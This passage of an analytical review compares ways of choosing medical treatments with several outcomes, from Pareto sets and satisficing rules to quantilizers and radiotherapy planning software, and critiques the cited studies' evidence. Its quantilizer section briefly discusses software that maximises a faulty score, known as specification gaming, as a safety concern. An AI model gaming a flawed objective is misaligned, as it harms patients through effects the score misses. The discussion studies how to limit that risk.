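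Adding quality of life as a third outcome turns the line of possible weights into a triangle, with one outcome at each corner and a coloured region for each drug. In the group that had stopped because of side effects, the choice usually depended on the importance given to weight gain and hardly at all on the balance between symptoms and quality of life, probably because those two improve together. A doctor could therefore learn most of what she needed by asking only how much weight gain mattered to the patient. With three outcomes, no starting drug was ruled out for every patient, so perphenazine and quetiapine became options again.

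Badly chosen scales can make the picture misleading. When Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy multiplied the BMI score by 50, the regions for two of the three drugs shrank to slivers at one end of the line. A patient who set a slider to the middle as a moderate position would have treated one point on the original BMI score as equal to 50 points on the symptom score. The drugs stayed in the same order along the line, but a program that tested only a grid of weights could have missed risperidone.

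Like the weighted sum, the method also misses F. F gets no region, so a patient limited to 11 days would never see it. The boundaries in the CATIE analysis have no margins of error, as Lizotte and colleagues acknowledge, so the sharp lines between colours look more certain than the data justify.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

Patients in CATIE faced two decisions in 18 months. The AI Clinician makes up to 18 decisions in three days, and an insulin controller makes far more, so nobody could choose from a set of Pareto-optimal options each time. One alternative is to choose the weights on the objectives once and give them to the policy along with the patient's measurements. A policy trained for many different weights would also not need retraining when the weights change.

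*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three such policies with three conventional ones on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive-care records. The two objectives were lower mortality and a shorter stay. The most successful adjustable policy was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and it took the weights as part of its input. The conventional policies learned from a reward that weighted the two objectives equally, and could not adjust when the weights changed.

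Bansal and Sharma's results give only weak support for their conclusion that the transformer adapts well to changing priorities. They used two methods of off-policy evaluation: reweighting past patients, as described earlier, and fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The table compares the transformer with the strongest conventional rival under each method. Brackets give the width of the confidence interval.

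| Weight on mortality | Transformer, reweighting | CQL, reweighting | Transformer, fitted Q | DDQN, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.883 | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 (0.149) | 0.883 | 0.612 | 0.569 |
| 0.4 | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.883 | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.883 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 (0.532) | 0.883 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 | 0.529 | 0.574 |

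CQL and DDQN are standard algorithms that each produce one fixed policy. With all the weight on mortality, the transformer scored 0.913 under reweighting, but its interval was 0.621 wide, so this score cannot be distinguished from CQL's 0.883. At equal weights CQL was slightly ahead, although the paper bolds the transformer's score as the best. At a weight of 0.4 the transformer fell to 0.560, which is hard to reconcile with steady performance across preferences.

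The transformer's ranking also depends on the evaluation method. Under reweighting, it is ahead when mortality has most of the weight. Under fitted Q evaluation, it is ahead when the weight on mortality is between 0.1 and 0.7, though only barely near 0.7, and behind DDQN from 0.8 upwards. A doctor who cared mainly about survival would get opposite advice depending on the estimator. The intervals for fitted Q are only about 0.002, but they don't account for any bias in the fitted predictions.

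CQL's constant score of 0.883 is odd too. A fixed policy's score at any weight is a weighted average of its scores on the two objectives, so a constant score means the two were equal. That would be quite a coincidence if many patients contributed to the estimate, and CQL's two scores clearly differed under fitted Q evaluation. Perhaps a few patients dominated the reweighted estimate. An effective sample size would help settle this, but Bansal and Sharma don't report one.

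Length of stay is a poor objective because a patient who dies on the second day has a short stay. Bansal and Sharma don't explain how their reward treats early deaths. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem with costs that stop at death, where a plan that only minimises costs can favour shorter survival, so the results also need survival-based measures. Removing dominated policies doesn't solve this, because a policy under which many patients died early could have the shortest average stay and would then be Pareto-optimal.

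A display that put mortality next to length of stay would at least expose such a policy. But the benchmark reports one weighted total for each setting, so at the intermediate weights a reader can't tell how much survival the transformer traded for a given reduction in length of stay. Newer methods don't yet have better clinical evidence. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, presents a method that handles weights not used in training, but tests it only in simulated control tasks with no patients.

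### How many options, and how to show them

The Pareto set tends to grow with the number of outcomes, because each new outcome gives a treatment another way to be better than its rivals. Suppose a hospital has 20 treatments whose results on different outcomes are unrelated. On average, 3.6 of them are Pareto-optimal with two outcomes, 7.3 with three, 11 with four and 14 with five. Real outcomes are usually related. If stronger drugs both work better and do more harm, the set is larger. If two outcomes improve together, as symptoms and quality of life seem to in schizophrenia, the second adds fewer treatments to the set.

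If designers leave out an outcome, they may remove the treatment that a patient would have chosen, as the depression trial suggests. If they include everything that might matter to somebody, hardly any treatment drops out, and the patient has to read a table of perhaps 14 treatments and five outcomes, or 70 numbers. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the outcomes in the calculation but ask the patient early on which two or three matter most to her, and show those first.

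Diagrams also work for only a few outcomes. The weights for two outcomes can be shown on a line and those for three on a triangle, but Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy had no practical method for more than three. Radiotherapy planners, who may have a dozen objectives, instead use sliders to move through the possible plans.

For a small set, a list of steps may be easier to use than a full table. Starting from the treatment with the best survival, it shows what each move would cost and gain:

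| Step | Survival lost (points) | Harm avoided (points) | Days saved a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| B to C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C to D | 6 | 3 | 2 |

A patient can go down the list and stop before the first step that isn't worth it to her. This works for anyone whose preferences fit a weighted sum, because each step is a worse trade-off than the one before. Patients might not use such a list in practice, however.

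Adding F to the list makes it unreliable to compare treatments one step at a time. Moving from A to F loses 1.5 points of survival and avoids only four points of harm and one day of treatment. A patient with the default weights would reject that trade and stop at A, even though B, the next treatment after F, is the best one for her. Showing F helps the patient who can manage 11 days a month, but it can mislead others unless they compare each treatment with all the rest.

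## Satisficing rules

A patient with a long list of Pareto-optimal treatments might prefer to say what would be good enough and take any treatment that qualifies. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gave a formal model of choosing this way, which he later called satisficing. He argued that people can't do the calculations that maximising requires and often have no weights for comparing different outcomes. His simplest example is someone selling a house who treats any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. With several outcomes, an option is acceptable if

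*Vᵢ* ≥ *kᵢ* for every outcome *i*

where *Vᵢ* is the result on outcome *i* and *kᵢ* is the minimum, or aspiration level. At least three other rules now go by the same name or a closely related one:

| Rule | What it accepts | What it still maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum levels | Any treatment that meets a minimum on every outcome | Nothing |
| Near-best | Any treatment whose scalar score is within a set margin of the best | The score, to find where the margin starts |
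| Robust satisficing | The treatment that stays acceptable under the largest error | The size of that error |
| Quantilizer | A random pick from the top-scoring share of ordinary behaviour | The score, within a limit on departures from ordinary behaviour |

### A minimum for each outcome

Suppose a hospital accepts any treatment with at least 80% survival, at most a 12% risk of serious harm and at most 10 treatment days a month. In the worked example, A fails on harm and days and D fails on survival, which leaves B, C and E. A hard constraint with the same limits on harm and days would pick B, which has the best survival of the treatments that meet them. Simon compares the two procedures to two calculations in linear programming, one that checks whether a plan is feasible, meaning within the limits, and one that finds the best feasible plan. A satisficing rule turns the objective, here survival,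 into another limit and stops after the feasibility check.

E doesn't belong in the set, because B and C both dominate it. If the software chose the first acceptable treatment it checked, a patient could get E just because it was listed first. Removing dominated treatments prevents this. It can't empty the set, because any treatment that dominates an acceptable one is at least as good on every outcome and so meets the same minimums. The hospital then chooses between B and C, and can keep E in reserve for a patient who is allergic to both.

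Simon's own rule is stricter, since it requires every possible result of an option to be satisfactory. No treatment for a serious illness could pass, because any patient might die. A clinical version has to set its minimums as probabilities, as in the example, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable.

Sometimes no treatment meets every threshold. For the frailer patient whose risk of harm is 12 points higher under every treatment, all five exceed the 12% limit. In Simon's account, people search for more options, or their aspiration levels fall when acceptable options are hard to find. But the treatment selected depends on which level is relaxed. Raising the harm limit to 16% makes C acceptable, with 84% survival. Raising it only to 13% and lowering the minimum survival to 78% makes D acceptable instead. Choosing between these adjustments means weighing six more points of survival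 against three more points of harm, which is the kind of trade-off that the thresholds were supposed to avoid.

### Treatments close to the best

The near-best rule starts from a scalar utility. With the default weights, a margin of three points accepts A (84.8) and C (82.9) as well as B (85.2). Offering all three partly protects patients from wrong weights. The patient with weights of (1.5, 1.5) loses 14 points on her own scale if the hospital gives her B, but only 1.5 if she chooses C. D would suit her best, but the rule accepts D only if the margin is at least 7.5 points, and it then accepts E too.

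*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) extends this rule to treatment in several stages and applies it to sepsis. A reward that counts only survival may rate several doses about equally, even if their side effects differ. The software is therefore meant to return all the near-equivalent treatments and let clinicians choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out.

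The obvious method is to keep every treatment within, say, 5% of the best, assuming that the best treatment follows. But a clinician might pick a slightly worse treatment every time. Over the 18 four-hour blocks of a three-day stay, losing 5% at each could leave 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best possible value. Tang and colleagues instead judge each treatment by the worst later choices that the sets allow:

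π(*s*) = the treatments *a* for which Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − ζ)·V\*(*s*)

*s* is the patient's state, π(*s*) is the recommended set and ζ is the margin. V\*(*s*) is the value of the best policy. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward of giving treatment *a* now and the worst treatment in the recommended set at every later stage.

The algorithm first estimates V\* by ordinary reinforcement learning, then replays the patient records. For each recorded treatment, it builds a provisional set of treatments for the patient's next state and finds the worst one. It then moves its estimate of the recorded treatment's value towards the immediate reward plus the value of that worst treatment. If the set is empty, it uses the best treatment instead.

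Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a unique solution within the margin if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the end of treatment. If all the later treatment sets are within the margin, the best current treatment must be too, so the current set always contains at least one treatment. The sepsis application meets neither condition, because patients can return to an earlier state and death has a reward of −100. Including time in each state would prevent these returns.

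They tested the method on 20,940 patients from the Boston records. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment. Two off-policy estimators gave values of 91.6 and 92.2 for the best single-treatment policy, and 84.3 and 89.7 for the policy that chose from the sets of recommended treatments. The doctors' observed average was 73.1. Choosing from the sets therefore lowered the estimated value by 8% or 3%. The 8% loss exceeds the 5% margin, even though the estimate averages over the recommended treatments and the margin is supposed to cover even the worst of them.

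Most of the sets looked sensible to the critical care physician on the team, with similar volumes of fluid grouped together. But very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor often counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that heavy treatment and no treatment led to similar outcomes. The score could also be wrong, because the records contain so few very sick patients who went untreated.

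The margin can't help distinguish these explanations, because it is based on the same learned score that may be wrong. If the score overrates a dangerous treatment, the set will include that treatment and may exclude safer ones for scoring too far below it. But a set does make some errors easier to spot. A doctor who sees "maximum dose" and "no treatment" offered as equivalents has good reason to distrust the software, whereas either recommendation alone might look plausible.

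### What a 5% margin means

Tang and colleagues chose a percentage margin because a fixed loss that a stable patient could tolerate might be devastating for a sicker one. But a percentage depends on where the scale has its zero, which the utility theorem leaves arbitrary. Sun and Tang, in their 2025 work on the same task, scored death as 0 instead of −100. If the reward counts only survival and there is no discount for delay, a 5% margin has these effects:

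| Survival with the best treatment | Lowest accepted survival, death = −100 | Lowest accepted survival, death = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | No treatment qualifies | 38.0% |

With death scored at −100, a patient with a 95% chance of survival can lose more than two percentage points of that chance, while a patient with a 60% chance can lose only half a point. Tang and colleagues found more near-equivalent treatments for healthier patients and suggested that the choice matters less when a patient is stable. They may be right, but their margin would produce some of this pattern either way. A designer can avoid the problem by stating the margin in percentage points of survival and letting it vary with the patient's condition.

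Sun and Tang kept the 2020 study's approach to dose levels but went back to recommending one treatment at a time. They compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. One- and two-hour blocks did best overall in one training setup, but the trend changed in another. The choice of block length could therefore move a treatment in or out of the 5% margin.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed margin with confidence intervals, for a single decision. One of its methods finds the treatment whose interval has the highest lower end, then keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches that level. Suppose the scores in the worked example are each uncertain by two points either way. B's lower end is 83.2 and C's upper end is 84.9, so C stays. If more data reduced the uncertainty to one point, C's upper end would be 83.9 and B's lower end 84.2, so C would drop out. With valid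 95% intervals, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing a best treatment. But its size depends on how much data there is, and the method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a 2.3-point difference matters to patients.

The value of a set of treatments depends on which one the clinician picks, which may not be known in advance. Tang and colleagues assume the worst pick. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* offers two other assumptions, that clinicians pick at random or that they pick treatments in the proportions past doctors used. If clinicians choose better than chance, the value under random picks is a lower bound on what the set achieves.

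### The treatment that tolerates the most error

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, defend satisficing because some decisions depend on facts that no amount of calculation can supply, whereas Simon was concerned with people's limited ability to calculate. A man considering prostate surgery may know his risk of impotence but have no idea how he would feel about living with it, or how wrong his guess might be. They recommend that he first decide what result would be acceptable, then choose the treatment that gives an acceptable result under the widest range of errors in his estimates.

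Robust satisficing is still a maximising rule, because it maximises confidence in a good-enough result. It differs from minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The worst case under every treatment for a serious illness is death, so minimax can't distinguish between the treatments, while robust satisficing can.

We can apply it to the worked example by keeping the same minimums but writing 80% survival as a 20% risk of death. The table gives the proportion by which each estimate could rise before exceeding its limit. A treatment's robustness is the smallest figure in its row.

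| Treatment | Risk of death | Serious harm | Treatment days | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 67% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 200% | 233% | 25% |
| E | 18% | 9% | 11% | 9% |

A and D fail even if the estimates are right, so C wins. But if the analyst measures the error in survival as a proportion of survivors instead of deaths, B wins, even though the treatments and minimums are the same. Measured this way, B's survival can fall by 9% before it reaches the minimum, and C's by only 5%.

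Choosing between these scales requires some view of which errors are more likely. Robust satisficing was supposed to avoid such judgements when there is no basis for probabilities. *Tough enough?* (2022) examines whether the rule's appeal depends on implicit use of the probabilities it is meant to avoid, and the example gives some support to this idea. The method is probably more useful for testing a choice than for making it. A doctor can ask how much more a patient would have to dislike a side effect before another treatment became better, without knowing how likely that is.

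### Sampling from ordinary care

A quantilizer limits how far software can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), calls it a formal version of satisficing. In medicine, the software would rank treatments by score and keep the top-scoring ones that together make up a share *q* of ordinary care. It would then pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often each is ordinarily used.

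Let γ(*a*) be the probability that ordinary care gives treatment *a*, and P(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer gives it. Because the quantilizer spreads its choices over a share *q* of ordinary care, P(*a*) is never more than γ(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

Σ P(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ γ(*a*)·*c*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected cost under ordinary care. If the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, the expected value of any unmeasured cost is at most ten times its ordinary level, even if the designer never thought of it. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same ceiling on cost. A quantilizer is thus a maximiser under a hard constraint that limits departures from ordinary care rather than harm.

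Suppose doctors give A to 10% of patients like the one in the example, B to 40%, C to 30%, D to 15% and E to 5%. The default weights rank B first, and B alone fills the top tenth, so the quantilizer always gives B, as a maximiser would. B becomes 2.5 times as common, and unmeasured harm can rise by at most that factor. If a faulty score ranked A first, every patient would get A, and unmeasured harm could rise by the full factor of ten. The random choice therefore offers little protection when there are only a few treatments and each is common.

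A tenfold limit is reassuring only if the unmeasured harm is rare. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000 under ordinary care, the limit allows it to affect at most one in 1,000. If it affects 2% of patients, the limit allows 20%, and if it affects more than 10%, the limit rules out nothing. In intensive care, where old records omit much of what happens to patients, unmeasured harms may often be common enough to make the limit less reassuring.

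Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. Suppose a drug is dangerous only if given at a high dose in two consecutive blocks, and doctors give a high dose in 10% of blocks, independently. They give two in a row 1% of the time. A quantilizer that chooses separately in each block, using a score that favours high doses, would do so every time, or 100 times as often. Ranking whole courses of treatment would restore the tenfold limit, but the records contain too few examples of most courses to estimate how common each one is.

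The bound also assumes that any effects the score omits can only be harmful. Doctors often choose a treatment based on bedside observations that are never recorded, so ordinary care has unmeasured benefits too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating ordinary behaviour guarantees a minimum level of performance. In his experiments on three simulated tasks (driving a car between two hills, making a robot hop and playing video pinball), quantilizers did better than software that maximised a faulty score. But they clearly beat imitation only on the robot task and did somewhat worse on the other two, so much of their advantage over maximisers may have come from copying people.

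*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution of behaviour would come from. Hospitals record what doctors do, which gives medicine an unusually good source. But if doctors share a harmful habit, a quantilizer based on these records can copy it or make it more common.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, tried a related approach on patient records. They used decision trees to group patients whom doctors treat similarly, then kept the few most common treatments in each group. One version of the policy chooses among these in their usual proportions. If the treatments it keeps make up 80% of ordinary care, none becomes more than 1.25 times as common, so unmeasured harms can rise by at most a quarter at each decision. Another version picks the treatment with the best average outcome, which gives up some of that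 protection. They estimated that their policies did better on average than current practice in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Estimates for reinforcement learning policies were much less precise, because those policies departed further from what doctors had done.

### The benefit a patient forgoes

A rule that stops at "good enough" can deny a patient a better option. Under the hospital's minimums, C is as acceptable as B, although four more patients in every hundred die with C. The blog post *herbert simons satisficing life* (2011) describes satisficing as obviously reasonable for choosing a restaurant but "perhaps flatly unpersuasive" where life and death are at stake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that weaker optimisation in AI systems generally would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

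Simon considered the objection that even if $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices for a house, any sensible seller would prefer the higher one. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A patient waiting for a donated liver faces the same problem, and her best rule is to accept an offer that is at least as good as what she can expect from waiting. But this reply does not cover most patients, who can compare all their treatments at once.

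He also replied that gains above a certain level may add little value. This is plausible for treatment days if a patient can easily manage eight a month and cares little about cutting them to seven. It is implausible for survival, because raising it from 84% to 88% saves as many lives as raising it from 76% to 80%.

When estimates are noisy, the treatment with the highest score often has a score that is too high by chance, so a satisficing rule that chooses one scoring nearly as well may forgo less benefit than the scores suggest. This supports accepting any treatment whose score is within a margin of the highest, with the margin about as wide as the uncertainty, but not setting a fixed minimum that treats 81% and 88% survival as equally good however strong the evidence.

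The effect of a satisficing rule also depends on who makes the final choice. If the software shows B and C with their expected results, a patient who cares most about survival can take B and loses only the chance to consider A. If the software has to choose, C being acceptable is not a good reason to pick it for her. The software could instead pick the treatment with the best survival among those that meet the limits on harm and days, but that rule uses hard constraints again.

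## Radiotherapy planning as a test of the designs

In theory, limits, rankings and satisficing rules can often be rewritten as one another. Radiotherapy is one of the few parts of medicine where working software uses all of them, so there is some evidence on how they compare in practice.

Radiotherapy planners decide how to distribute radiation through a patient's body. The tumour needs a high dose, but the beams can't reach it without irradiating healthy organs. For a throat cancer, doctors might prescribe a dose of 70 grays (Gy) to the tumour, keep the spinal cord below 45 Gy, and give the mouth, larynx and saliva glands as little as they can. With 10 to 20 organs around the tumour, protecting one often means exposing another. The machine also has far more settings than anyone could choose by hand. Some of the proton plans in *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton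 Arc Therapy* (Kong, Huiskes and colleagues, 2025) have more than 2,500 small spots of radiation, each with its own intensity.

### How each design chooses a plan

In the traditional method, a planner gives each requirement a penalty *fₖ*, which grows as the dose *d* departs from what the requirement asks for. The software then finds the settings that minimise

Σ *wₖfₖ*(*d*)

where *wₖ* is the weight on requirement *k*. As *Trading robustness* (2025) explains, the weights determine where on the Pareto surface the plan falls. But they don't express anyone's values. The planner guesses a set of weights, looks at the dose, changes them and runs the software again until the result looks right. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, point out that the quality of the plan then depends on the planner's skill, and that the doctor often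 sees the dose for the first time when the plan needs approval.

Language models can now do some of this trial and error. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a test on 35 cervical cancer cases where two general-purpose models took an average of 9.8 and 16.3 minutes to adjust a plan. In *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System* (2026), the model starts from a physician's stated aim. When the aim was to protect one patient's right parotid, a salivary gland, an ordinary model lowered the gland's mean dose from 28.8 to 26.01 Gy, just above the hard limit of 26 Gy. A version with further training lowered it to 21.08 Gy.

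Hard dose limits usually protect organs like the spinal cord, where damage at a single point can be disabling. If the limits conflict, someone has to relax one. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of gastric cancer, planners relaxed the limits on the organs with the largest violations. Under this rule, the hardest organ to protect loses its protection first, however much it matters to the patient. Doctors also break limits deliberately. In the study by Müller and colleagues, one physician exceeded the brainstem limit to treat a brain tumour more fully. Dosimetrists, the technicians who make most plans, usually keep to the limits.

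A wish-list combines hard limits with ranked objectives. *MR-Linac Radiotherapy* describes how Erasmus-iCycle, software from a Rotterdam hospital, minimises the first objective within the limits, adds the result as a new limit, and repeats this for each objective down the list. The software returns one Pareto-optimal plan, so nobody has to choose among alternative plans. The lung cancer wish-list in *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE* has hard limits that include maximum doses to the spinal canal and to the nerves of the arm. Its ranked objectives are coverage of the tumour, then mean dose to the lungs, the heart and the oesophagus.

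Strict rankings work badly for the five treatments in the worked example because no two tie on survival. They work better in radiotherapy planning because a machine with thousands of settings can cover the tumour equally well in many ways, which leaves room to protect the lungs and then the heart. Someone still has to write the ranked list of goals. For the lung list, an oncologist and an expert planner tuned it on five past patients and adjusted it after trying it on four more. The method is now a commercial product, and *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow* reports checking a head and neck list against manual plans for 20 patients.

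Pareto navigation lets the doctor choose a trade-off after seeing the options. The software first computes a set of plans by optimising many weighted sums of the objectives. With *n* objectives it needs at least *n* + 1 plans, and the program that Müller and colleagues used makes about 4*n* by default. Each objective has a slider, and when the doctor moves one, the software blends the stored plans and immediately updates the displayed dose.

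Blending also removes most of the problem with treatment F, the option that no weighted sum selects. Radiation doses add up, so 40% of one plan and 60% of another is itself a plan. Weighted sums can therefore find the whole surface, as long as a blend's penalty is never worse than the weighted average of its plans' penalties. Some measures doctors use to judge plans, such as the share of the rectum that receives at least 65 Gy, lack this property. *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy* notes that most automated methods therefore don't optimise these measures directly. The machine may also be unable to deliver the blend exactly. *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* found differences between the navigated plan and the final one in both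 commercial systems it tested.

### When a plan is good enough

According to Müller and colleagues, many physicians accept any plan that meets the protocol's dose goals, even if another compromise would suit the patient better. This is satisficing with a minimum for each outcome. A Dutch hospital's experience suggests that the minimums leave out a lot.

The hospital introduced software called BRIGHT for prostate brachytherapy, in which a radioactive source briefly enters the body through thin tubes. BRIGHT generates up to 1,000 plans and plots them on a curve. One axis shows each plan's margin on the tumour coverage goal it is closest to failing, and the other shows the same for the organ goals. Plans that meet all 11 goals lie in what the developers call the golden corner. Barten, Pieters and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning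 in clinical practice* that each of the first 14 patients had several plans in that corner.

In 13 of the 14 cases, staff adjusted the chosen plan by hand, often because of where the tumour lay within the prostate. Four of the adjusted plans no longer met all the goals. In one, only 45.6% of the base of the seminal vesicles received the intended dose, against a goal of more than 95%. The clinicians may have had good reasons, but either way, the protocol's goals weren't enough to determine which plan they wanted. Planning took a median of 42 minutes, including 26 minutes on steps the team would like to eliminate.

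ALMo, a newer system that Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) built for cervical brachytherapy, combines most of the designs. It has two sliders for each outcome, one for a limit that the plan must meet and one for an aim that it should reach if possible. For the bladder, a typical limit is 6.01 Gy and a typical aim is 5.13 Gy. A plan above the limit scores minus infinity. As the dose falls, the score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at the aim, then more slowly until 4.25 Gy, below which further reductions don't raise the score. The software isn't given the weights the clinician would put on these scores, so it searches for a small set of plans that includes a good one for any plausible weights.

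For each of 20 past patients, a clinician graded the most appealing of three ALMo plans against the plan the patient had received. Thirteen of the ALMo plans were better and seven had "minor deficiencies". That grade covers both plans with dangerous hot spots outside the target and plans that failed to improve on the original, so it isn't clear how many of the seven were worse. In five further cases, planning took 17.6 minutes on average, compared with the usual 30 to 90.

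### Physicians at the sliders

Müller and colleagues asked physicians to navigate plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer who had already been treated. Dosimetrists had made the original plans, also with navigation software. The study therefore tests who should operate the software's sliders, but provides little evidence about whether sliders are better than other designs.

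The physicians' prostate plans gave less of the rectum and bladder a high dose but covered the target less completely. Their brain plans gave a higher dose to the brainstem and tended to give more to the tumour. Two weeks later, each physician compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had taken no part in the planning, also judged the prostate plans:

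| Judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, physician who had navigated | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, physician who had navigated | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physician who had navigated the prostate plans preferred their own plan in only two of ten cases. The second physician leaned towards the navigated plans, and the cases where each had no preference did not overlap, so the two must have disagreed on at least five of the ten. Neither tally for the first physicians was statistically significant, and the judges considered every plan clinically acceptable. The plans may have differed too little to matter, or doctors may have different priorities. The study is too small to distinguish these explanations.

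This kind of disagreement also occurs without sliders. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared automated and manual plans in 16 test cases. They gave different verdicts in five, although both accepted all the automated plans for clinical use. A blinded preference from one doctor is therefore weak evidence that one planning method is better than another.

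Navigation took the physicians an average of 10 minutes for a prostate plan and 16 for a brain plan. For the prostate, the average fell from 13 minutes in the first five cases to 7 in the last five, about the time a physician would otherwise take to review and approve a plan. For brain tumours, the researchers estimated that navigation reduced physician time by about 30%, but their estimates of the usual times came from interviews with staff.

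### Sliders against automated planners

Sliders look much slower in *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions* (Krayenbuehl, Zamburlini and colleagues, 2018). Three hospitals planned treatment for the same 16 patients with advanced head and neck cancer. RayStation had sliders, AIO and Auto-Planning adjusted the dose goals automatically during optimisation, and two versions of RapidPlan predicted achievable doses from a hospital's past plans. All five systems met the hard limits for every patient. For organs without a hard limit, plans within 3 Gy of the lowest dose ranked first, those within the next 3 Gy ranked second, and so on.

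| System | Mean dose to the mouth (Gy) | Mean dose to the submandibular glands (Gy) | Average rank | Staff time (min) | Computing time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Planning | 33.8 | 33.6 | 1.53 | 5 | 83 |
| RayStation | 31.3 | 36.9 | 1.66 | 116 | 218 |
| AIO | 36.1 | 35.2 | 1.83 | Under 2 | 31 |
| RapidPlan, second hospital's model | 36.3 | 35.5 | 2.00 | Under 2 | 28 |
| RapidPlan, first hospital's model | 34.1 | 38.2 | 2.23 | 15 | 27 |

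RayStation protected the mouth best, and Auto-Planning best protected the submandibular glands (saliva glands under the jaw). The difference between their average ranks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), and a patient who cared more about one organ than the other might reasonably reverse the order. Each hospital ran its own systems, so the results also reflect the people using the software.

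Staff time is a more serious problem for the sliders than computing time. It includes reshaping the target by hand to make the method work and setting up about 20 objectives for each patient. The computing times are out of date. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (2025) reports producing hundreds of plans within minutes, though for a different kind of treatment.

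A plan is Pareto-optimal only for the objectives entered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, made two navigated plans for each of 60 patients with cancer of the upper throat. One used standard dose limits as its objectives, and the other used doses that Auto-Planning had first shown to be achievable for that patient. The second approach lowered the mean dose to the larynx from 50.9 to 45.6 Gy and the dose to the swallowing muscles by 8.4%, with no significant loss for the tumour or the other organs. The first set of plans could therefore have been improved considerably, even though navigation should have made them hard to beat. The second approach took about five hours longer per patient.

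### Setting the sliders once for everybody

Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, used sliders to set up an automated planner. At each of two hospitals, they took ten past prostate patients and worked out with the staff which trade-offs the hospital preferred. The software stored the corresponding weights, then made one plan for each of 20 other patients without further navigation. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital compared these blind with the plans that the patients had received:

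| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Automated plan better | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Mean rectum dose, original plans | 29.0 Gy | 30.1 Gy |
| Mean rectum dose, automated plans | 25.3 Gy | 28.3 Gy |

The rectum received lower doses, but the high dose followed the shape of the target less closely. Both hospitals had accepted this trade-off during calibration. The first hospital's manual plans had given much more importance to shape than its staff said they wanted, apparently as an unintended result of trial and error. After seeing the results, that hospital changed its manual planning too, and the rectum doses stayed lower.

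The preference for the automated plans is clearer than any in the study by Müller and colleagues. However, the oncologist and dosimetrist discussed each pair of plans together, so their near-perfect agreement doesn't show that they would have agreed independently. Both hospitals stayed fairly close to their existing practice, although they could have lowered the rectum dose further. Every patient at a hospital gets the same trade-offs, which Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge may not suit everyone. They recommend comparing their method with navigation done separately for each patient.

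Wish-lists have the same limitation but make fair comparisons easier. Kong and colleagues used a single list to plan proton treatment for ten patients with throat cancer, changing only the directions of the beams, so no planner could have favoured one technique by working harder on it. Compared with the hospital's current six beams, 36 beams lowered the summed predicted risk of moderate dry mouth and swallowing trouble by 4.7 percentage points.

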